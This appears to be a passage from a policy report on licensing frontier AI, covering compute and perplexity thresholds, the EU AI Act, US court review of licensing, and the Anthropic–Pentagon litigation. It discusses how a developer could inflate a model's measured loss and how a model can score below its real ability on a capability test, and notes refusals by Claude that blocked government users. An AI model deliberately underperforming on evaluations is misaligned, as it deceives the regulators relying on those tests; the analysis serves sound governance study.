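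The same could happen at a gate on use. If a company announces that it will investigate any account sending more than 1,000 queries a day about software flaws, an attacker can send 900 from each of two accounts. Honest applicants benefit much less from knowing exactly what triggers an investigation than from knowing what earns admission.

Vague wording can fail just as badly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization", which, read literally, covers breaking a website's terms of service. Prosecutors charged several people on that basis before courts narrowed the law. One court warned that such crimes "invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts this case as another bad proxy, but the case also shows how loose criteria give officials room for arbitrary enforcement. The paper's cases were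 chosen to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how often rules fail.

### What a training-compute threshold measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or text fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to reach 10²⁶.

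The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the European Commission said the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, which no model had reached at the time, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

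Lawmakers based thresholds on compute because more of it had generally produced more capable models, and because developers can estimate it before training starts, while a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all small developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) says that such a threshold should not be an end in itself and needs a mechanism for updates.

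Compute has the same weakness as MTOPS. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5, as chips became cheaper and training methods more efficient. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and fall below the EU threshold in 2027, so the rule would miss more dangerous models. Cheaper chips would also let more developers cross the threshold with models that were no longer remarkable, so the rule would cover more harmless ones.

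This can happen without any developer cheating. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that companies already have a reason to use less compute, because it is expensive.

A compute threshold is meant to pick out models whose general abilities could be dangerous in many settings. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* objects that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. This is true of a model that screens hospital patients, for example, but that is a reason for a separate rule about hospitals.

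Changes in how companies train models have been more damaging to thresholds. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how companies got large gains after GPT-4 from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. The EU counts this stage towards its total for training computation. But models can also improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a threshold on training leaves out.

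### How the EU lets people challenge the number

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, though this threshold is not the Act's only test. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

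When it sends that notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that performs badly because the data were poor. It could submit test results showing that the model is far behind the best ones. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

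The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of weights, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is
- the number of users, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

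A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission may also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

In this report's terms, the compute figure is a rule, and the two exceptions to it are standards. Most cases need no judgement, so the Commission can spend its time on the few where the number seems wrong. Above the threshold, the provider has the burden of proving that its model is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties, while below it the Commission has to make the case for designation. A developer that reaches frontier abilities with 8 × 10²⁴ operations therefore avoids those duties until the Commission notices the model and designates it.

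The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act lets the Commission fine providers only from August 2026, so there is little experience by which to judge this design. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but not the arguments it accepts or rejects. Without those arguments, later applicants cannot learn what counts as exceptional.

### Whether perplexity would make a better limit

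In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a text, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

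and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, those figures mean that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 and 2.1 equally likely tokens.

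Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

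Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold measure because it reflects improvements in training efficiency. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes performed alike when their losses were equal. But those models shared the same training data, architecture and way of dividing text into tokens, unlike models from rival companies.

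Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their average losses per token are 0.96 and 0.80. The second looks much more advanced but is no better. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Testing all models on the same text would also matter, since each company currently tests on its own private code.

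Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the losses of Anthropic's models and welcomed work on shared measures, but had three objections to a limit based on loss. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces these objections in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. A later model, o3, reached 149 at roughly the same loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began improving again with GPT-5.3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As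 Measure of Intelligence*). A limit on loss alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. The uncertainty range is 35 to 75 per cent of the normal pace, and companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

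Kaplan expects that, and thinks more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". He also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. For instance, if a model with a loss of 0.68 put 5 per cent of its probability on nonsense tokens, its loss would rise to about 0.73 (0.68 − ln 0.95). The company could then pass a test that forbids losses below 0.70, and filter out the nonsense afterwards.

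A test meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous rewards low scores, and a model can score below its actual ability. Most licensing tests avoid this problem because they reward high scores, which applicants cannot easily fake if they do not know the answers. A gatekeeper enforcing a limit on capability therefore needs access to the model and its training records as well as its score.

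Kaplan's objections count heavily against using perplexity as the only criterion, but Pachocki did not quite propose that. Kaplan himself considers loss "a far better metric" than total training compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly judge that a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other proposals, and could be part of a better scheme. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

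### Starting with principles and adding rules later

If nobody yet knows what to measure, a regulator can start with a broad requirement and make it more specific as evidence accumulates. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. At first, developers would have to follow principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which are standards in the sense used here. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers followed them, and governments would urgently build up regulators' expertise. Over time, more requirements would become specific rules, such as a set procedure for testing dangerous capabilities.

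One argument against writing detailed rules too early is that they would go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Developers know most about new safety methods, while regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at prescribing them. Some requirements could still be rules from the start, such as a duty to report a serious incident within a fixed number of days, even if nobody can yet define adequate protection against a model that deceives its testers.

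Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles give developers less certainty than rules and cost more to enforce. Their advice also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. These two assumptions are in tension, because a regulator in that position may end up approving whatever the developer calls "safe and secure", as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The plan therefore depends on the government introducing close supervision along with the principles, since adopting the principles alone would in effect be self-regulation.

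They also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. A company with billions in revenue can pay lawyers and talk to the regulator every week, but a twelve-person security firm cannot. The argument is therefore stronger for a release gate with a few large applicants than for a gate on use with thousands of small ones, where Kaplow's cost comparison already favours rules.

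The move from principles to rules also doesn't happen by itself. Developers who have learned to satisfy a friendly regulator may prefer to keep the principles vague, and officials may enjoy the discretion. A legislature could set a date by which the regulator must either replace each principle with a rule or explain publicly why it cannot. Periodic reviews alone may not be enough, because *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that agencies often treat them as box-ticking too.

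### Publishing the criteria but keeping the questions secret

Gatekeepers can use secrecy to try to stop applicants from designing for the test, as the US government has chosen to do with its benchmark of hacking ability. They can keep at least two parts of a test secret separately, the criteria and the questions. Schools, for example, usually publish the syllabus and pass mark but keep the exam paper secret until the day of the exam.

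Testers have good reasons to hide the questions they use to test AI models. A developer that has the questions can train its model on the answers, or train it to fail on those questions alone. Some questions are also dangerous to publish, such as a task built around an unfixed software flaw. Neither reason normally justifies hiding that a test covers attacks on company networks, has 100 tasks and requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 30.

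Keeping a threshold secret also achieves less than it seems to. Suppose an account is investigated once it reaches a secret number of queries a day, somewhere between 1 and 1,024. An attacker who has disposable accounts and can tell when one is flagged can find the threshold in ten attempts by halving the range each time. An honest firm with one account can't experiment like that, so secrecy hurts it more. Secret thresholds work better when attempts are expensive or when the gatekeeper varies the threshold at random. The case for secrecy is also stronger when publishing the criterion would reveal a weakness, such as which attacks a government cannot detect.

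When test questions are secret, a refused applicant will find it hard to prove a mistake. A reviewer with security clearance could check the marking and run the model on fresh questions of the same kind. Fresh questions help because scores vary by chance. A model that can solve 27 per cent of such questions would score at least 30 per cent on more than a quarter of 100-question tests, but on only about 2 per cent of 1,000-question tests. The gatekeeper can also publish old questions once they are no longer dangerous, so that outsiders can judge whether they measured what was set out in the criteria.

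OpenAI measures its models' perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of their training, which stops them from memorising the answers. But because OpenAI keeps the code secret, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. An independent body could hold one secret collection of text, test every company's models on it, and publish the method and results. A company could still make its model score badly on purpose, so the testers would also need to inspect the model itself.

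## How courts hold licensing officials to account

An applicant who thinks an official ignored the published criteria, or made up new ones, can often go to court. Judges rarely know as much as the official about reactors or AI models, so they need a standard other than their own opinion for reviewing the decision. Legal theorists have long argued over what that standard should be, and American courts have developed many of their answers in cases about pamphlets, films, parades and guns.

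### What officials owe the people they govern

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. At first Rex decides each case without any rules. Later he keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct, writes them unintelligibly, lets them contradict each other, demands the impossible, changes them too often, and finally ignores them when he judges. Each failure corresponds to something Fuller thought law requires. A capability threshold for AI models that is kept secret repeats Rex's second failure, and a regulator that bans a redesigned chip "the very next day" risks repeating his seventh, changing the rules too often.

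Fuller thought governments could meet most of these requirements only to a degree, and that the requirements do not suit some jobs. When an agency allocates air routes or broadcasting frequencies, each award changes what is left for everyone else, so rules fixed in advance work badly. A developer with enough computing power to serve only 50 of 500 qualified security firms would have the same difficulty.

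The economist Friedrich Hayek put more weight on predictability. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wanted government "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people could foresee how officials would use their power and plan around it. He compared such rules to the Highway Code, which tells drivers how to behave on the road but not where to go. He also thought that having a fixed rule often matters more than which rule it is. That is true of which side of the road people drive on, but a badly chosen limit on a model's hacking ability can do harm even if officials apply it faithfully.

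Kenneth Culp Davis thought ideals like Hayek's "extravagant", because no modern government had managed without discretion and justice in individual cases often requires it. He wanted to confine, structure and check discretion, and objected only to discretion that was unnecessary. An agency could confine its own discretion by writing rules that limit it, and structure what remains through open plans, policy statements, rules, findings, reasons and precedents, and fair informal procedures.

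Davis also argued that agencies can write rules even on subjects they consider too new for them, because a rule can decide a few hypothetical cases without stating a general principle. An agency that cannot define a "trustworthy" user of a restricted model could still publish ten hypothetical applications, with its decision on each and the reasons. Applicants would learn a good deal from these examples, and a reviewer could ask why a real firm fared worse than a similar hypothetical one.

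### When officials license speech

American judges have been strictest with officials who decide who may speak. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech before it happens.

In the 1930s, the city of Griffin, Georgia, had an ordinance that banned handing out literature of any kind without the city manager's written permission. The ordinance gave the manager no criteria for deciding. Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious pamphlets without applying for permission and received a $50 fine, or 50 days in jail if she did not pay. In *Lovell v. Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance and held that she did not have to apply for permission before challenging it.

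*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) dealt with timing. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. Maryland let the censors take as long as they liked, and left it to the exhibitor to go to court after a refusal. In an earlier case, a film had waited four months for a first ruling and six for its final vindication. The Supreme Court did not forbid film licensing, but it set three conditions:

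- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- The court must decide promptly.

Under Maryland's system, a film could not be shown if officials did nothing. The Court's conditions changed this by requiring censors to act if they wanted to stop a film.

The Supreme Court addressed the criteria for granting permits in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969). Birmingham, Alabama, could refuse a parade permit whenever its commissioners thought that "public welfare", "decency", "morals" or "convenience" required it. When civil rights campaigners asked for a permit in 1963, Commissioner Bull Connor replied, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." The minister Fred Shuttlesworth marched anyway and was convicted. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that a law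 requiring a license for speech must have "narrow, objective, and definite standards", which are mostly rules in the sense used here.

*Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city whose mayor decided which newspapers could put vending boxes on the pavement. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, and the newspaper could appeal. By four votes to three, the Supreme Court held that these safeguards could not make up for the lack of criteria for granting or refusing permits. If the mayor wrote that a box was "not in the public interest", a judge would have no standard to test that reason against. A newspaper that needed a new permit every year might also soften its coverage of the mayor, and that self-censorship would never come before a court.

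The last point applies to any gatekeeper with repeat applicants. An AI company that needs officials' approval for every release has a reason not to criticise them, even if they have never refused it.

The Court has limited these protections. The *Lakewood* majority wrote that ordinary laws, such as those requiring building permits, seldom raise the same danger. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit system for large gatherings in parks. It held that officials need not meet *Freedman*'s conditions when their criteria do not depend on what anyone says, but they still need adequate criteria, and courts must be able to review their decisions.

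### Gun permits that officials may refuse or must grant

American states have used both discretionary and rule-bound gates to control who may carry a concealed handgun. In a "may issue" state, an official could refuse a permit to someone who met every listed requirement. In a "shall issue" state, the official must grant a permit to anyone who meets the requirements, which typically include a background check and often a safety course.

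New York was a may-issue state. Applicants had to show "proper cause", which the state's courts took to mean a need for self-protection beyond that of the general public. Robert Nash cited a string of robberies in his neighbourhood, but an official let him carry a gun only for hunting and target shooting. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the proper-cause requirement violated the constitutional right to bear arms.

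The majority ruled this way because it found no American tradition of making ordinary citizens prove a special need before carrying a gun in public, not because "proper cause" was vague. The decision therefore depends on a right to carry guns, and does not rule out may-issue licensing of things that nobody has a constitutional right to use.

In a footnote, the majority said it was not casting doubt on the licensing laws of the 43 states it counted as shall-issue. It described their criteria as "narrow, objective, and definite", a standard taken from *Shuttlesworth*, a case about parade permits. It also left open challenges to states whose long waits or high fees keep ordinary people from getting permits. Officials who lose the power to refuse applicants can still obstruct them in these ways.

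New York replaced "proper cause" with a requirement of "good moral character", meaning the temperament and judgement to be trusted with a weapon. A federal appeals court has upheld this wording on its face, but applicants can still challenge individual refusals. The new criterion is still a standard, and a legislature has a reason to want one: under a pure checklist, an official would have to license an applicant who has no criminal record but has been making threats. Some shall-issue states let officials refuse such an applicant if there is specific evidence of danger.

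### What a court asks about an ordinary refusal

Most licences do not involve speech or guns. A company refused a permit for a chemical plant, for example, usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside federal decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Judge Rita Lin went through the usual tests in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two rulings that year on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

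The agency has to give reasons for its decision, and the court judges the decision by those reasons, not by better ones the agency's lawyers think of later. The court normally looks only at the record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. A decision fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, overlooked an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. This list comes from a 1983 case in which a car-safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, on the grounds that the belts would not work well, without considering a rule that required airbags alone.

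An official's stated reasons must also be the real ones. In 2019, the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census. The department said it wanted the data to protect minority voters, but its records showed that it had decided to add the question before looking for a justification.

Agencies must also follow their own regulations, even those the law did not require them to adopt. In a 1954 deportation case, the regulations required an immigration board to use its own judgement. The attorney general had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted deported, and Joseph Accardi was on it. The Supreme Court held that Accardi was entitled to a chance to prove that the board had decided his case on the basis of the list. A published procedure can therefore protect an applicant from an official's superiors as well as from the official.

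This kind of review gives agencies wide discretion. A court can uphold a decision it doesn't think was the best one, as long as the record permitted it. When a court does reject a decision, it usually sends the case back, and the agency may refuse again with better reasons. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes, but they still defer to agencies' technical predictions. A refusal to license a model because it "may assist attackers" would be hard to overturn if a few competent tests supported the prediction.

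### Where review stops

Congress can block this kind of court challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts government actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's main rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. So if the Commerce Department refuses a company an export licence, the company cannot ask a court to decide whether the refusal was arbitrary. This matters for AI because the department used export controls in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

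The company could still bring some claims despite the exemption. It could argue that officials punished its speech or denied it a fair procedure, because the Supreme Court requires very clear wording before it will read a law as blocking constitutional challenges. The company could also argue that officials acted wholly outside their legal powers, but the Court keeps that argument very narrow and in 2025 compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

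Even where review is available, judges hesitate to question security decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employment board could not second-guess the denial of a security clearance. It reasoned that predicting who might betray secrets is a job for people trained to do it. Judges also see few of the relevant facts, and an error could lead to deaths. Those are good reasons for caution, but deference also gives officials a reason to describe ordinary disputes as security matters.

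Courts have been more willing to insist on a fair procedure than to question a security judgement. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but in 2014 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) held that Ralls should have had notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. In August 2026, the same court applied similar reasoning to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". It found the procedure unfair but left Hesai on the list while the government tried again.

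### Encryption code and model weights

The licensing cases would matter much more for AI if courts treated a model as speech. The nearest precedent began in the early 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US law then classed strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the code.

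Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a district judge held that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in 1999. It found that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, let some applications wait indefinitely and barred judicial review, so in effect they failed the tests from both *Shuttlesworth* and *Freedman*. But the panel ruled only on source code, not on object code, the version that machines run. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, which left no binding precedent.

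Model weights look more like object code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or explanation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, predict that the First Amendment protects the algorithms behind a model, and probably the text that people produce with it, but not the weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may tell people.

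Both could be right, because a law can restrict speech by restricting what people need to produce it. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. A licence for model weights could have a similar effect if officials refused to license models because of the opinions that tend to appear in their output. A licence that depended only on whether a model could break into hospital networks would be easier to defend, and a court might treat it like the park permits in *Thomas*.

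Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold licensing even if the First Amendment applied, as long as the licensing had procedural safeguards. They are more doubtful about classifying AI research as secret, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect that agencies would need a new law from Congress to license models, and they think ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

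*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any scheme to license weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is a sensible precaution, since a court that later decided weights were speech could strike down a scheme that lacked those protections. But the *Freedman* rules for film licensing cannot simply be applied to weights, because no court can recall weights once they are downloaded, whereas it can still stop later showings of a film that opens after officials miss a deadline. A legislature might therefore keep the deadline but send the case straight to a judge if officials miss it, with the weights staying private until the judge rules.

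Applicants may also have a right to a fair procedure, separate from any free-speech right. The Constitution forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without "due process of law". Mark and Scher call due-process concerns about licensing "negligible", but advise regulators to specify what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), a summary of the same project, presents this more as an obligation, stating that due process requires the government to define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

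A developer's protection would depend on how the licensing law is written. The Supreme Court has held that a person has no property right in a benefit that officials may grant or refuse at their discretion. If the law instead obliges officials to license every model that passes certain tests, a developer whose model passes can claim an entitlement, and officials must treat the claim fairly. Tight criteria therefore give applicants a right to a hearing and grounds to argue there, while applicants may have neither if the decision is purely discretionary. Withdrawing an existing licence, by contrast, usually requires notice and a hearing.

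### Two courts and one blacklisting

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested most of these protections at once. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

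On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

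The department made two formal designations, each under a different law, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
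| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where the company sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first designation on 27 August. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. In its four-page justification, the department had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the department tests every new version and decides when to install it, and many other suppliers could also tamper with their software.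 The department's only remaining ground was its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

The procedural failures were easier to prove, because a judge could identify them without expertise in AI. The department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, provided it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none was available, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress discussed any alternatives.

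Lin also found that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael finished his justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In his memorandum, he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment.

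On due process, she held that the government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first disclosing the evidence to it or showing any urgency. An earlier hearing could have cleared up the mistake about access to deployed models. She set aside the designation and granted an injunction against the wider bans, although the government remained free to choose other AI suppliers. By then, the government's lawyers had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate argument that the president had violated the separation of powers.

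Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had already refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a conflict.

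Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority found the procedure fair because the department had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then let it respond. It rejected the free-speech claim because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

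The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Section 4713 can apply to a supplier that is not an adversary, and a built-in refusal fits "manipulate" better than "subvert". MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government relied on this in September, when it told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions". Lin was also reviewing a ban on all federal use and a boycott by contractors, which are much harder to explain as careful purchasing than one department's decision to exclude a product.

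But the courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. Lin noted that the refusals in her record came from a commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them. The dispute over the overseas operation amounted to a question from an unnamed executive, and Anthropic's chief executive had afterward confirmed that the company had no objection. Lin saw no reason in these incidents to expect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit needed only a reason to doubt that Claude would do what the military wanted, and a single unexplained refusal might be enough.

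The two courts also approached motive differently. Lin required the government to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused in private, and found that it had not shown this. The D.C. Circuit treated the refusal itself as the reason for the measures. When a company argues publicly about the term it is refusing, the choice between these approaches can decide the case.

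Both rulings may still change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. In the other case, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

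Until a higher court rules otherwise, the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under section 4713. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its complaint fits Hayek's argument that people should be able to foresee how officials will use their power. A supplier that wants to refuse a contract term cannot now predict whether the Pentagon will treat the refusal as hard bargaining or as a threat to national security.

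## How drugs, pathogens, reactors, aircraft and chip exports are licensed

Refused applicants seldom reach a court, and people put at risk by a bad approval do so even less often. Both groups usually depend on the agency's own procedure. This section covers five US licensing systems, ordered roughly from the tightest criteria to the loosest: dangerous pathogens, aircraft, drugs, nuclear reactors and AI chips.

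### Pathogens: a list and a background check

In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring laboratories to register before they hold any pathogen or toxin on a federal list of "select agents." The list has about 60 entries, including anthrax and the Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture must review it at least every two years, considering how harmful and contagious each agent is and whether treatments exist.

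A laboratory's application describes the agents, rooms, staff and work, and includes plans for biosafety, security and emergencies. Registration lasts up to three years. Everyone who will have access sends fingerprints to the FBI for a security risk assessment. The law lists the people officials must refuse access to, including anyone with a conviction or pending indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, anyone a court has committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries the US designates as sponsors of terrorism.

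Officials may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation or acting for a foreign power. They have some discretion over this second group and none over the first. A refused scientist has 180 days to appeal in writing and can then go to court, although the reviewer and the judge may both rely on evidence the scientist never sees. The law requires officials to run the checks promptly but sets no deadline.

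A checklist can miss a dangerous person. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, sent the 2001 letters. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. Ivins kept his access under the new checks until 2007 despite a long psychiatric history. The government has since required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to go beyond the checklist and judge whether each person is suitable, both before granting access and afterwards.

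The list left a similar gap by not covering anthrax that a laboratory believed it had killed. In 2015, the Defense Department found that an Army site in Utah had for years sent samples containing some live spores to at least 86 laboratories. The list also controls samples but not published genetic sequences. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by post.

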